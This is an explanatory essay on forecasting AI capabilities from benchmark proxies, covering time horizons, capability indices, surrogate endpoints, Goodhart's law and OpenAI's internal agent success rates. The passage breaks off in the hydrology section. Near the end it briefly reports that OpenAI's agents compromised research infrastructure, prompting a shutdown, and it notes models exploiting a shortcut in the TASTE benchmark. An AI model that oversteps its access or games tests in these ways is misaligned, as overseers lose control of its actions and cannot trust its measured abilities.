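That is a weak reference for a quantity that grows this fast, and a trend line over release dates would have been a stricter one. A random split is also not a hindcast, because the held-out models come from the same years as the others. The test therefore mostly measured how well the line interpolates between the models it was fitted to, whereas a forecaster usually wants to predict results for a model stronger than any in the data.

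The remaining error depends on how much the horizons vary. If the held-out models' horizons had a standard deviation of two doublings, an R² of 0.85 would leave a typical error of √0.15 × 2 ≈ 0.77 doublings, or a factor of 1.7. An error of that size is small enough to place a model among its predecessors, but too large to reliably rank two models released in the same month.

Ho and colleagues repeated the exercise with single benchmarks in place of the combined score. Twenty of the 38 benchmarks were unusable because they shared fewer than five models with METR's data. The median R² across the other 18 was 0.62. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, had an R² of 0.75. SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench had negative values, which means their predictions were less accurate than guessing the average.

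Six benchmarks beat the combined score. FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, reached 0.97. But each of the six had at most 13 models in common with METR's data, and FrontierMath had about ten. If the 60/40 split was the same, the line fitted to FrontierMath was tested on only about four models. Ho and colleagues warn that very high correlations are easy to get with so few points.

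The warning also applies to their own result. The combined score covered about twice as many models, so perhaps ten were in the test. Treating the R² of 0.85 as an ordinary squared correlation from ten models gives a 95% interval of about 0.49 to 0.96, and GPQA Diamond's 0.75 is well within that range. These data therefore do not establish that a combined score predicts better than the best single benchmark. It does have clear practical advantages, because it does not saturate when any one test does and is available for more models.

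### The February 2026 predictions

Predictions published before METR's result avoid most of these problems. In February 2026, an independent forecaster predicted the time horizons of two new models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. Both had results mainly on recent benchmarks, so the forecaster first added four of these benchmarks to the ECI data and recalculated the capability scores. They then predicted the horizons using a regression on eight models from 2025, with extra weight on the strongest.

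The forecaster had also asked followers on social media, whose guesses averaged 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.7 for Codex. The regression gave a similar estimate for Codex but a far higher one for Opus, because Opus had scored very high on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that the fit ranked as the hardest benchmark. The forecaster did not trust the higher estimate and settled on personal estimates of about 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex.

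Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with results on many benchmarks. Adding these results made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-Bench Pro, a harder software test, look more difficult. Codex had a published score on SWE-Bench Pro and Opus had one on ARC-AGI-2, so Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus, although neither model's scores had changed.

The equation explains how this happens. If a capability estimate rests on one benchmark, then

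C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

where s is the score. Any revision of the difficulty D passes straight into C. On the Rosetta Stone map, lowering D by 0.1 cuts the predicted horizon by 31%. With many benchmarks the effect is smaller because the others hold the estimate in place, but new models often have only three or four results. The error will also tend to be largest for the models people are most curious about, since those are the ones that score well on benchmarks whose difficulty is still uncertain.

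METR later estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The forecast of 8.7 hours was 0.46 doublings too low. A simple trend forecast would have missed by a little more. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. With a doubling time of four months, the trend forecast for Opus 4.6 would have been 7.7 hours, which is 0.64 doublings too low.

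By those numbers, the forecaster had a skill of about 0.5 relative to the trend. This is weak evidence, because the interval contains every estimate mentioned so far and the 8.7-hour figure came as much from judgement as from the regression.

### Selective reporting by developers

The forecaster distrusted the regression mainly because developers choose which results to publish. Many scores for older models come from independent evaluators such as Epoch, but the first scores for a new model generally come from the company that sells it, which has an interest in showing the tests on which its model did best. Anthropic had published a score on ARC-AGI-2 but none on SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the one benchmark with results for both models, Codex scored 65% and Opus 63%.

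An invented example shows how large the bias could be. Suppose a developer runs ten benchmarks, and the capability estimates they imply scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.15 units. If it publishes all ten scores, the errors largely cancel. If it publishes only the four that imply the highest capability, their average estimate is about 0.13 units too high, and the Rosetta Stone map then overstates the horizon by 64%. Adding more models to the fit won't remove this error, because the equation treats a missing score as missing by chance.

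If every developer selected results to the same degree, the bias would partly cancel, because the map itself would be based on inflated scores. But developers differ in how much they select. Google published a long list of results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, including at least one that was relatively weak, so the forecaster placed more trust in the estimate for that model. The forecaster still lowered the 11-hour estimate because the earlier Gemini 3.0 Pro had come in 18.5% below its fitted value. Waiting for independent scores is safer, but it gives up some of the time that makes the proxy useful.

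### Predictions from Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic has published its own index since the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It follows Epoch's method and adds results from internal benchmarks. Because the company can run the same tests on all its models, missing results and selective publication should matter less. The models also presumably have similar skill profiles, since they come from one developer.

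Anthropic showed the index only as a plot, so a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch read the values off it and fitted a line relating the index to the log of METR's time horizon. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports an R² above 0.99 for the 50% horizon. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 with a new version of the plot, the consultant repeated the calculation in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*. The table gives both sets of predictions, in hours.

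| Model | First, 50% | First, 80% | Revised, 50% | Revised, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8 | 2.6 | 15.4 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | – | 20.0 | 2.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 40.3 | 5.5 | 33.8 | 4.6 |

Between the two versions, Anthropic reduced the number of evaluations behind the index from 25 to 11, and the prediction for Mythos fell by 16%, or a quarter of a doubling. An R² above 0.99 would suggest errors of at most 0.2 doublings if the horizons again vary by about two doublings. The choice of evaluations therefore mattered at least as much as the scatter around the line, and R² does not measure that effect. The fit is also less impressive than it looks because the index and the horizon both rise steadily from one Claude model to the next.

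METR's result for Mythos Preview seemed to refute the first prediction. The consultant had predicted an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours, but METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes, an error of 0.83 doublings. The revised prediction of 4.6 hours was off by 0.57 doublings.

But METR had tested an early version from February or March, while the index score was for the version launched on April 7. The UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two versions on some of its cybersecurity tests. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* argues that a similar gap in software engineering is plausible. Such a gap could explain the whole prediction error, though nobody can tell without measuring the launch version.

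The 50% horizon was no better as a test. The longest task in METR's set took 30 hours and very few took more than 16, so METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. Predictions of 20, 40 or 200 hours are all compatible with that. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* had pointed this out in advance and named the 80% horizon as the figure to check. The ceiling is a general problem for this kind of forecast, because people most want a proxy when the target has become too hard to measure, which is also when they can't check the proxy against it.

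Kinniment and colleagues eased the problem in November 2026 by adding much longer tasks, but the figures in circulation are second-hand. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information in reporting that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that means 40 hours at a 50% success rate, it is close to the nowcast of 30 to 40 hours that, according to Naam, Todd had derived from Anthropic's index. This comparison leaves open what either number implies about real research work.

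The same figures fit the prediction for Mythos less well. If the launch version had a horizon of 34 hours in April, a doubling time of 3.6 months would put the frontier near 87 hours by early September, when OpenAI released Astra. Astra's horizon of about 40 hours is less than half that. The index may have overstated Mythos's horizon, or Mythos may have been well above the trend and Astra below it. A gradual flattening of the kind Fithian's result suggests would also produce an overestimate. The Astra figure is a single rounded number from a news report, which isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

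### Forecasting from release dates

The predictions so far concern models that already existed and had benchmark scores. Forecasting what the best model will do a year from now requires an input whose future value is known, and the simplest is the date. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of predicting a benchmark score from a known input.

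The input is either the release date or the amount of computation used in training. Two methods fit an S-curve from the input directly to the score. The other four fit a straight line from the input to a measure of general capability, and an S-curve from that measure to the score.

One intermediate measure is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The other, called PC-1, is the first principal component of a table of benchmark scores. Earlier work found that PC-1 accounts for around 80% of the variation.

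Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method on the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it on the first two and predicted the third, and so on. This is much closer to a hindcast than a random split is, because each method is fitted only on models older than those it predicts. They scored predictions only for frontier models, which are those that beat every earlier model. The table gives the root-mean-square errors, where 0.1 is ten percentage points.

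| Intermediate measure | From training computation | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Relative to forecasting directly from release date, forecasting through Elo has a skill of about 0.42 and forecasting through PC-1 about 0.57. A likely reason is that the direct method must fit an S-curve to the few models at the frontier, whereas the indirect methods can fit the S-curve to every model and need the frontier models only for the straight line. The intermediate step does not always help. Forecasting from training computation through Elo was by far the worst of the six methods.

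Release date was a poor predictor of scores across all the models. Pimpale and colleagues found an error of 0.146 when they used it, against 0.068 for PC-1. Small, cheap models come out all the time, so a recent model is not necessarily a good one. Release date is a much better guide to the best model at a given time, but the frontier results are noisy because few models in each group qualify.

Pimpale and colleagues made their forecasts by predicting Elo from date and then the benchmark score from Elo. This method had come second, but they chose it because almost every leading model has an Elo rating. They forecast that in January 2026 the best model would solve 54% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with a simple set of tools, the same for every model, and 87% with the best publicly known software built around the model.

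The difference comes from elicitation, the effort put into getting a model to do its best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% with the simple tools and 62.2% in the best public setup. This may also help explain why SWE-bench Verified predicted time horizons badly in the Rosetta Stone test, since outside scores for different models often come from different setups.

Scores over the following months were broadly in line with the higher forecast. A commenter in tdo's thread put the best score at 75% in August 2025, up from about 64% in April. If scores kept rising at that pace on the logit scale, they would reach about 85% in January 2026. Pimpale and colleagues had worried that their forecast might be too cautious because it left out the gains from letting models compute for longer before they answer, but there is little sign in the mid-2025 scores that it was too cautious.

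The method is more likely to overestimate scores as they approach the top. Its S-curve for SWE-bench Verified ends at 100%, but a benchmark with faulty tasks has a lower ceiling, and scores will stall there even if Elo ratings keep rising. The 54% forecast is for simple tools and needs to be compared with scores from those tools. The 75% figure is not evidence against it, because leaderboard entries use far more elaborate setups.

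### Choosing cheap test items

Elo ratings and capability indices use whatever benchmarks are available. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) instead builds a cheap test to predict a particular expensive one. Its targets are four agentic benchmarks, which require a model to work through many steps with tools: GAIA, SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multimodal and SWT-Bench. The proxy items come from 19 benchmarks whose questions a model can answer in one go.

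Running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one SWE-bench Verified task costs about $1.19, so the full set of 500 costs nearly $600. Most of the ordinary items cost around a cent or less, so a proxy of 100 such items would cost about a dollar.

Choosing the 100 items is hard because the 19 benchmarks contain nearly 60,000 and only 14 models had scores on everything. A regression on all the items would fit the existing scores perfectly but fail to predict new ones, so Song and colleagues rate each item separately in two ways.

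The first rating is relevance, the absolute rank correlation |ρ| between the models' scores on the item and their average scores on the target. An item ranks high if the models that solve it are the ones that do well as agents. The second rating is how much the item contributes to the main patterns in the whole table of scores. A singular value decomposition extracts these patterns, much as principal components do, and gives each item i a weight V on each pattern c. The contribution, known as leverage, is

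h_i = Σ_c V_{c,i}²

Part of the budget of 100 goes to the items with the highest relevance, and the rest goes to those with the highest product h_i × |ρ_i|. Selecting by the product protects against items that match the target by chance in a few models but are only weakly related to anything else.

A linear regression then predicts the target score from the chosen items. The target scores are noisy because an agentic benchmark has only a few hundred tasks, so Song and colleagues randomly resample the tasks many times and fit the regression to the average scores from all the resamples. This makes the regression less likely to fit differences between models that would disappear with a slightly different set of tasks. To predict which of two models is better, they use a logistic regression on the difference between the models' item scores.

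To test the method, each of the 14 models was left out in turn and predicted from the rest. The mean absolute error was below four percentage points, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was above 0.80. The method picked the better model in about 85% of the 91 possible pairs, so it got about 14 pairs wrong.

Song and colleagues find that the natural alternative, running a random sample of the expensive tasks, costs about 100 times as much for the same accuracy. A rough calculation gives a similar result. For a model that solves 60% of SWE-bench Verified, a random sample needs around 80 of the 500 tasks to get the average error down to four percentage points. Each task costs more than a dollar, so the sample costs about $95.

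Some items may correlate with the target only by luck. With 13 models to learn from, an item unrelated to the target has about a one in a thousand chance of a rank correlation stronger than 0.8 in either direction. Among 60,000 such items, about 60 would correlate that strongly, enough to fill more than half of the proxy. (The figure is approximate because items scored as pass or fail produce many ties.) The Bahamas GDP study did not guard against this, but Song and colleagues do. They choose the items without using results from the model they are about to predict, so items that matched by luck should raise the reported error.

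The test is still easier than real use because, when the method predicts an older model's result, it can learn from models released later, and its training data may include close relatives of the model left out. A developer with a new model has only older ones to learn from, and if the new model is stronger than all of them, the regression has to extrapolate. The items may also need replacing, since an item that separated the 14 models will stop being informative once every new model solves it. The developer would then have to pay for full agentic evaluations of several recent models to choose new items.

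## When a proxy can stand in for the target

The cheap test items that Song and colleagues chose can predict a model's score on SWE-bench Verified. But that benchmark is itself a proxy, because most people want the score as a guide to how much programming an AI agent could do in a real job.

How good a proxy has to be depends on its use. The weakest claim is that the proxy and the target *correlate*, so that one tends to be high when the other is. A stronger claim is that the proxy *predicts changes*, so that an unusually large rise in it accompanies or precedes an unusually large rise in the target. The strongest is that the proxy is a *surrogate*, so that the effect of an intervention on the proxy, such as a new training method or a safety rule, is enough to judge the intervention's effect on the target. A barometer correlates with the weather and predicts changes in it, but it isn't a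 surrogate, because turning its needle by hand doesn't change the weather.

### Correlated levels and correlated changes

Any two steadily rising series correlate strongly, and a simple model shows by how much. Let a proxy x and a target y each follow a straight line with random departures:

x_t = a₁ + b₁t + u_t

y_t = a₂ + b₂t + v_t

If u and v are independent, the proxy contains no information about the target beyond the trend. Over T equally spaced readings, t has a variance of V = (T² − 1)/12, and the correlation is approximately

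r = b₁b₂V / √((b₁²V + σ_u²)(b₂²V + σ_v²))

Two unrelated series can correlate strongly just because both rise over time. For example, a proxy might gain 14 points a year with a scatter of two points, like the best ECI scores in the earlier example, while an unrelated target doubles every four months with a scatter of 0.6 doublings. Over two years of monthly readings, their correlation is 0.92, so R² is 0.84. That is about what Ho and colleagues found on their held-out models, although they compared strong and weak models rather than months. More data makes the problem worse, and with four years of readings R² rises to 0.96.

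One remedy is to subtract a fitted straight line from each series and correlate what remains. In the example, this correctly gives a correlation near zero. It fails if the trend is not a straight line. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious regressions in econometrics*, simulated pairs of independent random walks, series in which each value equals the last one plus a random step. With 50 readings per series, a standard test at the 5% level was significant for about three quarters of the pairs. A random walk can drift in one direction for a long time, and subtracting a straight line removes only part of the drift. Correlating the changes from one reading to the next solves this problem because the steps are independent.

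Measurement noise can hide a real relation between the departures of proxy and target from their trends. Suppose that these departures are identical, with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings, and that each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings. The measured departures then have a correlation of only 0.09/(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.36. With 14 models, the 95% interval around that value runs from −0.21 to 0.75, so a forecaster could not tell a perfect proxy from a useless one. An 80% chance of detecting the relation would require almost 60 models. In short AI series, neither a weak correlation between departures nor a strong correlation between levels is good evidence about whether a proxy works.

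### Prentice's criterion

Medical statisticians needed a stricter standard because a misleading proxy can kill patients. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, required that a test for a treatment's effect on the surrogate also be a valid test for its effect on the true outcome. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, his central condition is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

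Once a doctor knows the surrogate's value, knowing whether the patient received the treatment should not improve the prediction of the outcome. The surrogate must also be related to the outcome, because otherwise a treatment that did nothing would satisfy the condition.

Patients who have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress such heartbeats, so doctors expected them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (Echt et al., 1991) admitted only patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had suppressed. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. Irregular heartbeats predicted death well, but the drugs evidently also affected survival in a way that counting irregular heartbeats didn't capture.

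*Log-perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, usually after pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning from text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI commentator Zvi says the values OpenAI has published for a series of its models differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Over the same period, by Lee's figures, the time horizon rose from four minutes to about six hours, or more than six doublings. Zvi attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

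In Prentice's terms, the new training methods were a treatment that changed the outcome, time horizon, but barely changed the surrogate, perplexity. The flat stretch in perplexity may be partly an artefact, because between GPT-4 and GPT-4o OpenAI changed how it splits text into units, and the company says it had little unseen text to test on. But a forecaster who relied on perplexity would have missed most of the gain in time horizon.

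A proxy can be a valid surrogate for the target under one kind of intervention but not another. For example, perplexity might reliably indicate the effect of more pretraining but not the effect of whatever is done to the model afterwards.

### The surrogate index

A single early measurement rarely captures every way in which a treatment works. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine many. They use two data sets. In the first, an experiment, researchers know who received the treatment and can see the early results S and background characteristics X, but not the long-term outcome Y. The second contains S, X and Y for other people and need not include the treatment at all. Researchers use it to estimate

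h(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

The surrogate index is the long-term outcome expected from a person's early results. The estimated treatment effect is the average index in the treated group minus the average in the control group.

As an invented example, suppose that in older records, people who had a job in both of the first two quarters later worked 70% of the time, and people who had a job in neither later worked 30% of the time. If a training programme moves a tenth of its participants from the second group to the first, its estimated long-term effect is 0.1 × 40 = 4 percentage points.

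The calculation is valid only under three assumptions. First, the treatment must be as good as random once one accounts for X, which a randomised experiment guarantees. Second, given S and X, the treatment must carry no further information about Y. This is Prentice's criterion applied to the whole set of early results, and it would fail if the programme also awarded a certificate that helped people find work only years later. Third, the relation between early results and the long-term outcome must be the same in both data sets, and a recession between the two could change it. The second data set must also contain people whose early results resemble those in the experiment, or the researchers will be extrapolating.

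Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training experiment with nine years of employment records. An index built from employment in the first six quarters accurately estimated the programme's effect on average employment over all nine years, so researchers could have had the answer after a year and a half. Its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate, equivalent to having 1/0.65² ≈ 2.4 times as many participants. The index is more precise because it leaves out the chance events of later years. If the method's assumptions fail, the estimate will be biased despite its small standard error.

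The test was also fairly easy, because early employment and later employment are the same kind of quantity. Benchmark scores and the amount a new model speeds up research are different kinds of quantity, as heartbeats and survival are. To estimate one from the other, a forecaster would need a second data set of past models with both their scores and their effects on research. Even then, the forecaster would usually have to extrapolate, because the strongest new model would score higher than any model in the data.

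### Proxies that become goals

A relation estimated on past data is especially likely to break once people start trying to raise the proxy. Part of the problem is that selecting for a high score also selects for error. Let a proxy score be S = T + e, where the target T and the error e are independent and have the same variance. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring of 100 candidate versions of a model can expect its score to be about 3.5 standard deviations of T above the average. On average, only half of that advantage comes from T, and the rest is error.

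The developer can also raise e directly, for example by training on material that resembles the test. The score then rises while the target doesn't change, and a regression fitted to older models will overestimate the new model's target value. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control.

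Test material can get into training data by accident. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin identified 35 of the 46 families of longer tasks in METR's original test suite. Eleven had public solutions, and the tasks in another ten were public. He argues that memorised solutions would inflate the results by an unknown and uneven amount. They would also exaggerate growth if newer models had seen more of the material.

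Shortcuts in a test can have a similar effect. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark is meant to measure judgement in AI safety research. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that once a shortcut is removed, scores decline over time and fall below chance, with the steepest decline among OpenAI's models. He also suggests a more innocent explanation, that the "right" answers are partly matters of opinion and the models have a different philosophy of research.

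OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity as a metric for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes the field will agree on common limits. Such a limit would give developers a reason to manage the proxy. They could stop improving perplexity and put their effort into later training, which produced most of the gains between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. They could also change how they split text into tokens or which text they test on, since both affect the score.

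### How often agents succeed at OpenAI

The time horizon is a good case for testing these distinctions because it has become a proxy for how much AI research AI could do. METR's own researchers have listed several ways their tasks differ from that work, and Witkin repeats them. In METR's tasks, a program scores the result, no other agents take part, resources are rarely scarce, a single mistake seldom causes failure, and the environment usually changes only when the AI acts on it. In real workplaces, as Lee points out, tasks depend on other tasks and goals shift along the way, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well.

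OpenAI has published the most detailed data on real tasks. It reports a rise from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, in addition to the rise from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours between March and October.

When OpenAI first published such data in September, it said an AI agent had classified each task as a success or failure. It included only tasks for which it could find a definite outcome, and dropped any point on its chart that had fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Task lengths were estimates of how long a human would have taken, whereas METR usually times people doing the work. Leaving out tasks whose results nobody can check probably makes agents look better, because those tasks tend to be open-ended.

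The September data also showed that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI updated its method in November, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the new rates cover tasks completed without human intervention. Joining the two series therefore requires care.

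Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI, TechRadar and the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Some categories are broad and may include others.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
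| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

With differences this large, a change in what researchers delegate can look like a change in ability. If 43 of every 100 tasks switched from serving code to monitoring, the overall success rate would rise by 23 points with no improvement in the agents, which equals the entire increase on two-to-four-hour tasks. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which kinds of tasks they delegate as the models got better. Between January and August, agents' work on monitoring and technical help grew notably, which would raise the overall success rate. Researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower it if those tasks are harder for agents than others of the same length.

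### The 33-fold gap

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compared these data with the 80% time horizons predicted from the ECI by the usual rule of thumb. The predicted horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Google published its figure with its Gemini 4 Argon model, and the figure covers only one period. If the ratios refer to Naam's internal horizons of 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, the predictions were about 8.8 and 6.2 hours. The gaps are 5.0 and 5.4 doublings.

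Naam had already raised OpenAI's number to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools. Impossible requests matter a great deal at the 80% level, because if they make up a fifth of all requests, no agent can reach 80% success at any task length. If they make up a tenth, an agent must succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. In OpenAI's October data, the log-odds of success fall by about 0.46 each time the task length doubles. On a curve with that slope, removing the impossible tenth would make the 80% horizon 2.9 times as long but the 50% horizon only 1.4 times as long. The size of the gap therefore depends on the share of impossible requests, which outsiders can't measure, although Naam says that none of his overall conclusions change much within the plausible range.

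The two measures of task length also assume people who work at different speeds. METR times skilled people who are new to the codebase, while OpenAI's estimates presumably refer to people closer to its own researchers. Naam accepts that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster than the people METR times. If the full factor of ten applies, the gaps shrink to factors of 3.3 and 4.1, or about two doublings each. Naam apparently did not adjust Google's figure for impossible requests, so these could account for much of Google's remaining gap.

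Witkin has further doubts about METR's human times. He estimates that the original study had about three successful attempts per task, from people recruited mostly through METR employees' professional networks. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour, which in his view rewarded slow work. It also paid bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour for finishing quickly and successfully, so the net effect on their speed is unclear. If people did take too long, the published horizons are too long, and correcting them would narrow the gap further.

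None of this rescues the time horizon as a direct description of research work. A 40-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can take over a researcher's week. But the horizon could still be useful for forecasting changes. If the horizon on real work is always g doublings shorter than the benchmark horizon, then

log₂ H_work = log₂ H_benchmark − g

and both grow at the same rate. A constant gap of five doublings simply means that real work lags the benchmark by 20 months, assuming a four-month doubling time. A forecaster could subtract the gap and carry on.

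### Whether the growth rates agree

Naam argues that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. If he is right, the benchmark also fails to predict changes, at least at that level of reliability.

As a rough check, we can draw METR's logistic curve through each month's two published success rates, placing them at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of OpenAI's two ranges.

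| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5.0 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same four success rates give a 50% horizon that grew nearly as fast as METR's benchmark and an 80% horizon that hardly moved. The two differ because the log-odds of success rose more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve.

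The result for the 50% horizon is more trustworthy than the one for the 80% horizon. All four success rates are below 50%, so the 80% horizon lies far outside the data. If the October rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes, with a doubling time of 4.7 months, while the 50% doubling time would have been almost unchanged at 4.6 months. The curve is also visibly wrong at the top, because it gives 16 minutes without any adjustment, whereas Naam got that figure only after raising OpenAI's own. His estimate presumably uses the success rates on shorter tasks, which makes it better evidence about the 80% horizon than this extrapolation.

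Even so, a slowdown between June and October could come from a change in the requests rather than in the agents' abilities. With a four-month doubling time, only one doubling is expected over that period. If researchers became more ambitious and the share of requests that were impossible or too vague to complete rose from 5% to 10%, that alone would cancel almost nine tenths of a doubling at the 80% level, but only about a quarter of one at the 50% level.

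OpenAI also shut down its container service for training on July 20, after its agents compromised research infrastructure, and restored it with significant new restrictions. Some tasks may therefore have become harder for reasons unrelated to the models.

Growth on messier tasks gives some support to the idea of a constant gap. METR scored its original tasks on 16 features that make real work difficult, and Witkin thinks the headline result should have been that no model at the time succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. This is a strong point about the level of performance, but METR's paper also found that success on the messier and tidier halves had improved at similar rates, which is what matters for forecasting changes. However, those models are now well over a year old, and even the messier tasks were ones that a program could score.

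The 80% horizon may also be the wrong target for some purposes. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount in one question and 30% of its computing power in another. These are opinions about a hypothetical trade, but they suggest that agents are already very valuable when they succeed less than half the time. If a researcher can check a result in ten minutes, an agent that completes a three-hour task half the time saves a lot of work.

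### Tasks that need judgement

OpenAI's data cover only tasks whose outcome someone can establish, so they can't show how well agents choose research directions or tell a good experiment from a pointless one. METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes tasks that require this kind of judgement. According to Newsroom America, which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score the designs, none of which METR staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

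METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The bar was presumably lower than what a model would need to be useful in practice. Two verbal ratings a year apart aren't enough to calculate a growth rate, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

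*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports similar evidence from interviews at OpenAI. Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas behind the company's recent Astra models. Pretraining specialists said they had worked out some solutions together with OpenAI's Codex agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas.

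Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, is a reason to expect performance on the two kinds of task to diverge. It has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm. More reinforcement learning could therefore lengthen the time horizon considerably while improving research judgement much less. The time horizon would then fail Prentice's criterion for reinforcement learning, the intervention that developers now use most heavily. The same problem arises when forecasters judge biological risk from written tests instead of laboratory trials.

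### Scales without fixed intervals

Comparing growth rates also assumes that equal steps on a scale represent equal amounts of progress, which can't be established from the data alone. In the ECI, the size of a step depends on the logistic curve that links capability to benchmark scores. On that curve, an improvement from 88% to 95% on a benchmark counts for about 96% as much as one from 50% to 73%. A cumulative normal curve has nearly the same shape and usually fits test scores about equally well, but using it would lower that figure to 77%. Both curves rank the scores in the same order, but the distances between models differ, so the choice of curve can affect whether progress appears to be speeding up.

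The time horizon has a natural unit, the hour, but measuring progress in hours leads to odd conclusions. By that measure, the gain from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, from about five hours to about 12, was larger than all earlier progress in AI combined, although it was only 1.3 doublings. A logarithmic scale seems more sensible, perhaps because the time people need rises roughly exponentially as tasks get harder. If so, steady improvement in the difficulty an AI can handle will appear as exponential growth in hours.

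Agreement between two scales doesn't prove that either has meaningful intervals. METR's original suite, by Witkin's count, combined 66 single-step tasks of up to 30 seconds with 104 longer ones. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, the measured trend will steepen as models move from the short tasks to the long ones, even if progress is steady. The ECI could steepen at about the same time because benchmark designers introduced many reasoning tests just as reasoning models appeared. Both scales would then show an acceleration that hadn't happened.

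A measurement can be useful before its scale is perfect. Mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed between their fixed points, but they were useful long before physicists had a theory of temperature that could explain the difference. Similarly, a forecaster who wants to predict a specific quantity, such as the success rate on four-hour tasks at OpenAI, doesn't need to know what one unit of capability is. Within the range of past data, changing the proxy's scale makes no difference as long as the scores stay in the same order and the forecaster lets the data determine the shape of the relation between proxy and target. Beyond the strongest model measured so far, the choice of scale matters, because a straight line on one scale can be a curve on another.

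## Dividing forecast skill among starting estimate, inputs and model

A forecast based on a good proxy can still be badly wrong. The starting value may be off (*initial condition error*), the things that drive the target may develop differently than expected (*input error*), or the model may produce a wrong answer from correct information (*model error*). These errors have different remedies, so it is useful to separate them. For example, better measurements today won't help much if most of the error comes from next year's inputs.

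Hydrologists have practical ways to divide forecast skill among these sources. When they forecast a river's summer flow, the initial condition is the water already in the snow, soil and ground, and the inputs are the coming rain and temperatures. The same division applies to AI forecasts, but it is easier to understand in hydrology, where researchers can rerun forecasts for past years.

### A store with memory

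A simple model of a slow quantity is a store that keeps part of its contents from one step to the next and receives something new each time:

S(t+1) = φS(t) + u(t)

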